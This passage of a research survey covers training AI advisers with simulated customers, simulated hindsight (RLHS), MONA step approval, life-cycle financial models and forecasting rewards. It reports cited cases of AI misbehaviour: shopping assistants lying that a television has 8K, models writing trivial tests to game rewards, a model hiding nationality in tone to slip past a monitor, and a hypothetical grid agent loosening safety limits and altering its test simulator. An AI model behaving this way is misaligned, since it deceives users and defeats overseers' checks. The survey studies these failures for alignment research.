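Wei and colleagues also found that some fabrications were mistakes. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising when their own claims were unsupported by the evidence. Training them to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. The list of evidence makes such a penalty practical, and a product description could do the same in sales.

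### How closely simulated customers resemble real ones

El and Zou told every simulated customer to buy one of the two products, but real shoppers can leave without buying. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied this difference in 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who used a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model a real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the parent's next message, and compared that with the parent's actual message.

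The simulation closely matched parents who eventually paid, but it made those who did not pay seem too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25 per cent of their messages, compared with 14 per cent for their simulated versions. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45 per cent of real replies and 75 per cent of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. After a neutral question there was almost no difference. An agent trained against these simulated parents would therefore learn to pitch too much. Telling the simulator that the parent could lose interest corrected the average, but only by making simulated buyers too reluctant.

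Chen's evidence comes from one service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly, and relies on a language model to classify the messages. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that simulated users were also too cooperative in English. They compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and scored their similarity to people from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's customers, scored 72.1. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The AI agent handling the requests succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports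 a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

Predicting clicks is a narrower task, and the results are mixed. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses real headline tests from the website Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the real click rate by about 0.12 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted a fall, but of only about 0.045 points. The direction matters most for choosing between two texts, but an average over many tests does not show how often the model would pick the better of two particular headlines.

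In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated clicks on one Google advertisement for a jelly product and compared them with real clicks from five groups of people. Their best prompt missed the daily number of clicks by 26 per cent on average. A prompt that stated a typical click rate gave an error more than four times as large. The error could easily be larger for a new product, because the best prompt included a hint that younger adults ignore advertisements more, which was true of this campaign, and the researchers chose that prompt using the same campaign's results. Every group also saw the same advertisement, so the experiment did not test whether simulated clicks can be used to compare different texts, which a developer training a model to write needs to do.

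Data from real people can make simulators much better. *TwinStore* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with the receipts of real households. Before calibration, a classifier trying to tell the two apart scored 0.80 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After calibration it scored 0.56 to 0.62, not far above the 0.52 it scored when comparing a household's earlier receipts with its later ones. But households mostly buy what they bought before, so realistic receipts are weaker evidence of how people would react to a new sales pitch.

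How a simulator learns from human data also matters. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. When they rewarded replies that an AI judge found similar to the real ones, the judge's scores rose, but human raters never preferred the model's replies to the real ones. Before training, they had preferred the model's replies in 36.5 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers instead trained the model to assign real replies a high probability, and let it reason first, that figure was 49.75 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the replies were indistinguishable. A developer who trains simulated customers by rewarding whatever an AI judge finds realistic may therefore over-optimise them for the judge's scores before using them to train a sales model.

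### Two audiences that see only the pitch

Simulated audiences are far cheaper than real ones. All of El and Zou's experiments took about 75 hours on a single processor, plus fees for the OpenAI models, and a typical training run took one or two hours. AdLlama depended on millions of texts written by advertisers, each seen by at least 2,000 people, and only a large platform has such a record. But that record gave Meta reactions from people who were going about their lives and did not know they were rating anything.

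Neither audience could check the pitch against the product before reacting. El and Zou's simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the original description, so the model was not penalized for inventing a silicone case. The people in their follow-up study did not see the description either. Facebook users can look at the product page, but only after their click has counted. El and Zou note that real people may know facts that expose a fabrication, which would then earn less reward. A developer using simulated customers can supply the missing facts by adding the true description to each customer's instructions, or can simulate what happens after the purchase.

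Meta's method would be hard to apply to personal advice, because it needs thousands of people to see the same text. An answer about leaving a particular accounting job with 60,000 dollars in savings has one reader. A developer could easily show it to 20 simulated accountants instead. But if they behaved like Chen's simulated parents, more of them would still be considering the café after an encouraging answer than real accountants would.

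## Simulated hindsight for shopping advice

If a simulation continued past the sale, the simulated customer could find out what she had bought before judging the advice, and penalise a false sales claim. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants this way and called the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A customer gives a foresight rating if she rates advice before its consequences appear, and a hindsight rating if she first sees the consequences, real or simulated.

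### Three televisions and a false assurance

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture, and wants the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three televisions, and only the assistant can see their details.

| Choice | Price | Resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
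| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings told her that A and C had 8K resolution, but then recommended B as the cheapest set with 8K. She believed it and bought B. If she rates the service now, she has reason to be pleased, because she thinks she got what she needed for $428 less than C. Her rating should be lower if she first learns that B does not meet her need. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

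The last column shows the true utility of each choice. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Compared with the best purchase, which scores 1, overpaying by $422 lowers the score by only 0.23, while buying a television without the required feature lowers it by 2. A score of −1 would be too severe for a shopper who could return B.

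### Whose beliefs determine the reward

Liang and colleagues express the difference between the two ratings with two formulas. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s a possible state of the world (such as B having 8K or lacking it), and θ what she cares about. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if s is true and she acts as z leads her to act. Then

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z; θ)

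hindsight value = Σₛ P(s | w) · EU(s, z; θ)

Here b(s | z) is the probability that the customer gives to s after talking to the assistant. P(s | w) is the probability that a simulator gives to s, based on its own information w. The formulas are otherwise identical.

Suppose, as in another of the paper's examples, that none of the televisions has 8K. An honest assistant tells the customer this, she leaves without buying, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest assistant tells her that the cheapest set has 8K. If she is 95 per cent convinced and buys it, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90. If she is only 60 per cent convinced when she buys it, the foresight value is 0.20. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie, and the reward is larger when the customer is more convinced.

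A simulator that uses the product table gives the television no chance of having 8K, so the hindsight value of the lie is −1. A poor simulator might give it a 20 per cent chance, for a hindsight value of −0.6, but honesty would still score higher. A more convincing lie could change what the customer buys, but it would not change the simulator's estimate, because the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

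This protection depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 70 per cent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of recommending it would be 0.4, and training would favour the recommendation. Nothing the assistant says can cause such an error, but the assistant can learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator already overrates. The rater also reads the conversation alongside the outcome, so the assistant's charm can still influence the rating directly.

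### Training the assistants

Liang and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and outcomes and judged the service. The shop sold ten kinds of product. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified.

For each of 10,000 training comparisons, a simulated customer dealt with two shops and chose the one that had served her better. In the immediate version, she chose based on the conversations. In the hindsight version, she first learned how her purchases had turned out. The researchers trained some assistants with a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, and others directly on the comparisons.

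The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with PPO. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first assistant were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been much better off buying nothing. Hindsight raised utility to 0.18, a modest improvement on buying nothing. The last row tests the argument about inaccurate simulators. The assistant's own model predicted outcomes less accurately than the larger one, but using it lowered utility by only 0.06.

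Training directly on the immediate comparisons was less harmful than PPO, with a utility of −0.51, probably because PPO optimized the same misleading signal more strongly. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses.

The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, which measure whether a model can avoid or recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Sycophancy, measured by how much users' stated preferences shifted the model's answers, changed much less, from 68.5 per cent to 70.0 and 66.7 per cent respectively. The researchers describe the generalisation as robust, which seems fair for hallucination but generous for sycophancy.

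The customer's hindsight in these experiments was partial because she learned only about the product she had bought. In one failure the paper reports, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and told her it was the only suitable option. She bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome would have confirmed that her racks were adjustable, so she would have had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version that revealed all the information, and it brought satisfaction and utility closer together. For advice about a life, that version would require knowing how the person's other choices would have turned out, which is unavailable.

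### Two hundred shoppers

Language models supplied all the training feedback, so the researchers recruited 200 people to test the finished assistants. Each person was given a shopping task with a required feature and talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate comparisons and the other on hindsight comparisons. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide whether to buy. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

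| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Higher immediate ratings tended to go with higher utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, but there was no significant relation among those who used the other assistant. Immediate ratings may therefore be a reasonable sign of good advice only until a developer trains a model to get high ones.

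The advantage in utility is large, at 0.59, but the study used only ten shopping tasks, and the assistants gave the same reply to everyone who asked the same question in a task. The reported p-values, such as 0.00000004 for utility, therefore overstate the certainty. The participants also wanted 8K because the researchers told them to, and spent no money of their own.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B about the better shop in all ten cases. This is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. The check also provides little evidence about individual customers, who can disagree with the majority, or about the excessive interest that simulated buyers showed in the matchmaking service.

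### When no table holds the answer

In the shop, the outcome of a purchase is already fixed when the assistant speaks. A simulator can work it out from the customer's choice and the contents of the table. If the accountant asks whether to open her café, the simulator has to predict rents, customers and her stamina, which no table contains.

It also becomes harder to keep the assistant's words away from the simulator. The shopper's decision is one letter out of four, but the accountant's is a plan she carries out over years, and much of it may come from the assistant's answer. The simulator needs the plan to predict how it will go. If the answer also mentions that her bookkeeping gives her an advantage most owners lack, the simulator may predict a better outcome. A developer could give the simulator only a plain summary of what she does, but whoever writes the summary must decide whether her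 bookkeeping is a relevant fact or encouragement.

Then there is the question of how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight comparisons approach perfect ones as the period they cover grows. With discount factor γ and a view of N steps, the part of the difference in utility that lies beyond the view is at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in one step. If each month of the accountant's life counts 2 per cent less than the one before, a year of hindsight could miss up to 77 per cent of the largest possible difference between two answers, and ten years up to 9 per cent. The theorem covers only what happens after the view ends. Mistakes in the simulated years are a separate problem, and they would probably grow as the simulation continued. The researchers themselves expect that processes with many stages will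 need simulations that adapt to the person and the context.

*Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback* (Gupta, 2026) is the main extension so far, and it is theoretical. It replaces the single judge with a panel of simulated people who each act on the advice, and averages the results. Gupta assumes that a foresight rating equals the true benefit plus a persuasion bias. Grading outcomes removes the bias if the simulator is calibrated, meaning that its average grade for each kind of person matches the true benefit.

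If the simulator's grades can be wrong by up to η in either direction, it can rank two answers wrongly when η is more than half the true difference between them. Suppose the market stall is 0.1 better for the accountant, on a scale from 0 to 1, than opening the café immediately. The simulator would have to be accurate to within 0.05 to guarantee the right ranking. A crude simulator is good enough for the television question, because the right answer is much better than the wrong one.

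Gupta also considers simulated people whom the assistant can fool into reporting a good outcome. For example, an honest answer might be worth 0.62 and a manipulative one 0.60. If fooled people give the manipulative answer full marks, it gets the higher average once more than 5 per cent of the panel are easy to fool. The proposed defence is to discard the highest and lowest grades before averaging, and to test every answer on a random panel so that the model cannot choose its judges.

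The defence is guaranteed to pick the best answer only if that answer beats the others by a large margin. If 2 per cent of the panel are easy to fool and the developer discards 5 per cent of grades at each end, the margin must be more than 0.24, even with an unlimited panel and a perfect simulator. Two defensible answers about a café could easily be closer than that. The defence may still rank them correctly, since 0.24 is a worst-case figure.

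No experiment has yet shown whether the panel improves on RLHS. In June 2026 the project's repository, *rldf*, by aryan-cs, listed all its planned experiments as pending, including a direct comparison with RLHS. The version of RLHS that Liang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 covers the same three settings, and there seems to be no independent replication.

### Approving steps before seeing their results

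Some researchers think rewarding outcomes becomes dangerous once models are capable enough, because a model may get the rewarded result in a way that people don't understand and wouldn't have allowed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes the opposite of hindsight. An overseer judges each step by how useful it looks in advance, and the actual result doesn't affect the reward.

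MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the overseer is not, so the model can still learn long plans if their steps make sense to the overseer.

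MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through several steps that would not have earned it separately. Suppose an assistant advises the accountant for a year and is rewarded according to her rating at the end. In the first week, it suggests that she judge the café by the number of customers. In the last week, just before she rates the assistant, it congratulates her on how many customers she has, although the café loses money on every cup. Ordinary training would reinforce the first suggestion because it led to the high rating. Under MONA, the reward for that suggestion would depend only on how an overseer judged it in the first week.

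Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

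In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same figures as worrying when the teacher was English. MONA removed this behaviour.

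The researchers then based the reward on an outcome instead of the overseer's approval. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based the reward on the copy's decision. The training was still short-sighted, but the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a failure of hindsight feedback and name RLHS as the approach they disagree with.

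The loan experiment resembles RLHS, with the frozen model in place of the simulated customer. But its reward was wrong from the start, because it favoured decisions based on nationality when the researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. In the television shop, the utility score matches what the customer asked for, so steering her towards a high score does her no harm. The loan result therefore seems most worrying for advice whose outcome measure leaves out something important. An assistant rewarded when cafés survive two years might learn to write advice that keeps owners from closing, even if staying open uses up their savings.

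### A limit on goals written in advance

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument against rewarding outcomes. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. They claim that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people value.

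In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

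Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far a safe level of performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The formula divides by p because most good outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly.

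Suppose safe performance is 0.5, the benchmark for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. The 10,000 choices used to train each shopping assistant carry at most 10,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for a coding agent could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the model that judged the shops had already learned a great deal about human values from its training text, which also counts as information. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, but still assumes that one group's value reveals nothing about another's. People infer the value of one outcome from another all the time, and reward models do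 too, to some extent.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the starting point with even a little information about what people want. They suggest either limiting capabilities, by stopping training early or applying the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, or updating the objective as the agent acts. A shopping assistant that can only answer questions about three televisions is well within those limits. The argument would matter more for a highly capable assistant that managed the accountant's money and email for years with the single goal of making her café succeed.

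### Where the two sides conflict

MONA and RLHS hardly conflict when the model gives a single answer about a television. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer completes the reward hack in one step. They also find that a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results, which is the weakness of foresight that RLHS addresses. They want other methods, such as better oversight, to deal with this incentive.

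An overseer with the product table could reject the false claim about 8K before anyone bought anything. RLHS changes both when the customer rates the advice and what she knows at that point, and Liang and colleagues did not test a rater who had the table but rated the advice immediately. Much of the benefit may come from the extra facts, in which case an informed overseer could provide that part without simulating the future.

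RLHS and MONA conflict when advice looks wrong to an informed overseer but does well in the simulation. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program trained to play Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have learned it. Suppose a model tells the accountant to wait seven months and then open on a street that no café owner would choose, and her simulated life goes unusually well. RLHS would reward this answer, but MONA would do so only if the overseer could see why it should work.

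A strange move that wins at Go is a good move because the rules decide who has won, but a strange plan that succeeds in a simulated café may fail in a real one. Selecting answers by simulated outcome favours whatever the simulator overrates, and a strange plan with excellent results is a likely place to find such an error. For decisions like hers, the overseer's doubts should probably count for more than the simulation until someone has checked the simulator against real outcomes. For products with known features, the evidence favours simulated hindsight.

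The approaches also conflict when an assistant advises the same user over a long period. A developer who favours training on outcomes would want the state of the café after a year to affect the reward for every earlier answer, since some good advice takes that long to show results. Farquhar and colleagues would stop later results from affecting earlier rewards, because letting them do so allows a model to learn to set up a favourable rating for itself. They thought monitoring and correcting bad behaviour would be enough for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them, but they expected the trade-off to change as models improved.

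One way to combine the two is to score each answer separately with simulated hindsight and pass no reward back from later answers. The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker did almost exactly this, and the hidden signalling returned. Another option, which neither paper tested, is to give the overseer a veto, so that an answer earns its simulated reward only if the overseer, who has access to the facts, also finds its reasoning sound. This would block the unexplained plan for the café and still reward the honest answer about the television.

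## Financial advice scored in an economic model, and plans scored by a forecaster

A simulation of the accountant's life would deserve more trust if it were based on records of real lives. Economists have simulated people's finances this way for decades, using equations based on data about wages, job losses, taxes and share prices. Most other consequences of advice have no such equations, but developers have begun training language models to forecast events, rewarding them when their forecasts prove accurate. The economic models and the forecasting models are both partial world models, meaning that they cover only some consequences of advice.

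### A financial life in yearly steps

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used a life-cycle model, which follows a person's income, spending and savings year by year. Each simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. In any working year they may keep their job, move to another employer or become unemployed. While they work,

log income = age profile + lasting shocks + this year's shock,

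so a setback may pass within a year or lower someone's pay for much longer. Unemployed people get benefits, and retired people get a pension that depends on their past earnings. Savings can go into bonds, which earn 2 per cent a year after inflation, or into a diversified share fund, which earns 6.4 points more on average but swings by about 20 per cent from year to year. Individual shares and assets such as cryptocurrency are also available, with returns set so that a sensible investor would not want them.

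The model also needs a measure of how well a life goes. It adds up, over all years t,

βᵗ × (chance of being alive) × c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is spending, β says how much the person values later years compared with earlier ones, and γ says how much they dislike risky or uneven spending. Once a researcher has chosen β and γ, a computer can find the best decision for every age, income and level of savings.

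To get realistic questions, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI model: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 sets of messages. Only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The computer draws the messages of a 25-year-old respondent who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words, suggesting an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. A second, smaller model turns this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for the share fund. The computer then draws a pay rise and a year of market returns. The person turns 27 with $43,310,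 and the computer uses a different respondent's messages for the next year.

### What happened to people who followed GPT-5.2

By the standards of most economics textbooks, the advice was better than what the respondents were doing. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000, while almost everyone in the simulation had passed that amount by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller proportion in shares after about age 45.

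The advice on job loss was poor. When people's income fell by roughly half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even though most of them had savings to draw on. Under the life-cycle model's best plan, spending barely falls. GPT-5.2's advice on retirement spending was also cautious, with 98 per cent of recommended withdrawals at or below 4 per cent of a person's assets, the rate in a well-known rule of thumb.

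GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. Suppose someone has $10,000 in shares and $10,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20 per cent. Shares now make up 54.5 per cent of the total, and an investor who wants an even split should sell some. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings, not on moving existing savings, so the mix moved almost one-for-one with the market. In an earlier study of real households, the mix moved about half as much.

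The researchers also wrote a detailed "academic" prompt that gave the person's full finances and asked for life-cycle planning. It made spending steadier after a job loss but did not reduce drift. When given the respondents' own messages, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed much the same faults as GPT-5.2.

Messages written by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than messages written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended investing less in shares. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a single year, the recommended proportion in diversified shares was 0.96 percentage points lower for messages written by women, whichever label they carried, and another 0.54 points lower for messages with the female label, whoever wrote them. About two thirds of the combined difference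 therefore came from what people wrote and one third from how the model treated the label. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Vereckey, applies this split to the gap in lifetime wealth, but the experiment measured only one year's recommendations.

### Turning the score into a reward

Choukhmane and colleagues evaluated advice and did not train on it. But a developer could use the life-cycle model to score several answers to the same message, and would not have to simulate a whole life for each one. Solving the model gives V, the best lifetime utility a person can still reach from any situation. The reward for an answer would be

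utility of this year's spending + β × (chance of survival) × average V next year.

The second model would turn each answer into amounts, and the formula would score them in a fraction of a second. GPT-5.2's answers vary enough to learn from. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended spending typically varied by about $3,200 a year.

This method supplies the missing counterfactual, because a computer can simulate the same person with the same pay and the same market under two different answers, then calculate which one leaves her better off.

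Suppose the accountant kept her job but then loses it for a year. Her income after tax falls from $50,000 to $25,000, and she has $60,000 saved. One answer tells her to live on her benefits until she finds work, and the other tells her to draw on her savings. Ignoring interest and the risk that she stays unemployed, the plans look like this:

| | Live on benefits | Draw on savings |
|---|---|---|
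| Spending in the year without work | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Spending in the year back at work | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| Savings after two years | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Equivalent steady spending, γ = 2 | $32,100 | $35,000 |
| Equivalent steady spending, γ = 5 | $29,100 | $35,000 |

The plans cost the same, but the second scores higher because an extra dollar is worth more in a year when money is short. Training on this reward would probably correct GPT-5.2's advice about job loss, and might also correct the drift.

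The last two rows also show how much the penalty depends on the assumed value of γ. The first plan's penalty is about $2,900 a year if γ is 2 and $5,900 if it is 5. The assumed level of patience, β, matters even more. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice fits the model best when β is 1.034, which means valuing future spending above present spending. At that value, the same enjoyment counts 2.7 times as much in 30 years as it does today. At 0.96, a common choice in economics, it counts 0.29 times as much. A developer who chose 0.96 would therefore train the model to advise people to save far less, while choosing 1.034 would leave its saving advice mostly unchanged.

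Under this reward, the best answer would also be the same for everyone in the same financial position, whatever they had written. Four in ten respondents mentioned their attitude to risk when they asked about investing, and GPT-5.2 recommended slightly fewer shares to people who did. Training would tend to remove this adjustment, because the formula has one γ for everybody. Someone who would panic and sell after a crash would get the same advice as someone who would hold on. Training would shrink the effect of the gender label for the same reason. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that some differences in advice are justified because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, and that no clear benchmark exists for how advice should vary.

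The model treats family just as crudely. It adjusts spending for typical household size at each age, but it omits the accountant's support for her mother and gives no value to money she leaves to her children.

A model in training could also exploit the step that turns words into amounts. The second model is instructed to count debt payments as spending. Advice to pay $5,000 off a credit card that charges 24 per cent interest would therefore earn the same reward as advice to spend $5,000 on a holiday, although the repayment would save about $1,200 in interest over the next year. "Debt" was among the most prominent words in the respondents' messages. The second model is also instructed to treat an answer that names no amount to spend or save as advice to spend all of one's income. A reply that asked the accountant how much she had saved would therefore get the same score as reckless advice,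 even though it might be the most useful reply to a vague message.

The scoring also assumes that people follow advice exactly. Suppose that saving 12 per cent of income is best for someone who always saves half of what an adviser suggests. The best advice for her is to save 24 per cent, but the reward would favour telling her 12, and she would save 6. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's high savings targets may make sense because people may save less than they are advised to. In the job-loss example, the better plan works only if the accountant keeps her spending down once her salary returns. If she goes back to spending $45,000, she ends with $55,000 in savings instead of $65,000.

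The theory may be wrong in places. In standard life-cycle models, young people should hold a large proportion of their savings in shares, while GPT-5.2 recommended a lower proportion that rose until about age 45. Economists can lower the theory's figure by adding investment costs, or by assuming that job losses and market falls can coincide, as they do in many recessions. This economic model includes neither, so training might replace sensible caution with the model's mistake. The score looks most useful for catching plans that are mistakes under nearly any version of the theory, such as cutting spending sharply despite having a large cash reserve. Using it to make fine distinctions between two reasonable plans is riskier.

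### Learning to forecast from questions that have resolved

The life-cycle model covers wages and savings but not whether a café will attract customers. To score that plan, a developer needs a model that can predict almost any kind of event. The developer can train a language model to do this using events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. The model has to predict the outcomes, but the developer can already look them up and so can reward the model without waiting.

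In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p that the answer was yes. Its reward was −(p − y)², the same rule that could reward an adviser for leaving readers with accurate beliefs, but here y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Without the minus sign, this is the Brier score, for which lower is better and constant answers of 50 per cent score 0.25.

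On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model scored 0.215. The best trained version scored 0.190, better than OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.202. That version also learned from about 100,000 automatically written questions and averaged seven forecasts. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the best version closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

Betting sites have too few questions for large-scale training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. More than 40 per cent of the questions chosen at one stage contained their own answer, and training on uncorrected questions made the forecaster worse. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering. An 8-billion-parameter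 model trained on them matched much larger models at predicting events from May to August 2025.

Chandak and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier rule for open questions. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. If the true probability is p, the expected reward in their version is 2pq − q², which reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of at most 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to look for one. Trained on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. Adding a point for each correct answer raised the maximum expected reward for such a guess to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4 per cent. Rewarding only correctness made the probabilities unreliable.

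In the newest of these studies, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model also had to find its own evidence by searching the news. It forecast each of 1,028 events at several dates before the outcome was known. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent. Its Brier score, on a scale for questions with several possible answers where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence. The betting crowd still forecast much better than the model, typically giving about one and a half times as much probability to what happened.

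*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on questions that are still unresolved and rewards it once the answers are known. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average reward for a question and then divide by the spread of the rewards, and this division can distort a model's probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance, and the model's forecasts cluster around 90. If the event happens, the forecasts earn nearly equal rewards. If it does not, their rewards differ nine times as much, and this larger difference penalises overconfidence. Dividing by the spread cancels the penalty. The model's target then moves from 90 per cent to about 99, according to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive. Turtel and colleagues saw the effect in practice. When the algorithm divided by the spread, 39 per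 cent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when it did not. Ye and colleagues found that the division left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

### Scoring the café with forecasts

To score a plan, a developer could choose some outcomes that matter, ask the forecaster how likely each would be under the plan, and add up the probabilities with weights:

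score = Σ wₖ × P(outcome k, given the person and the plan).

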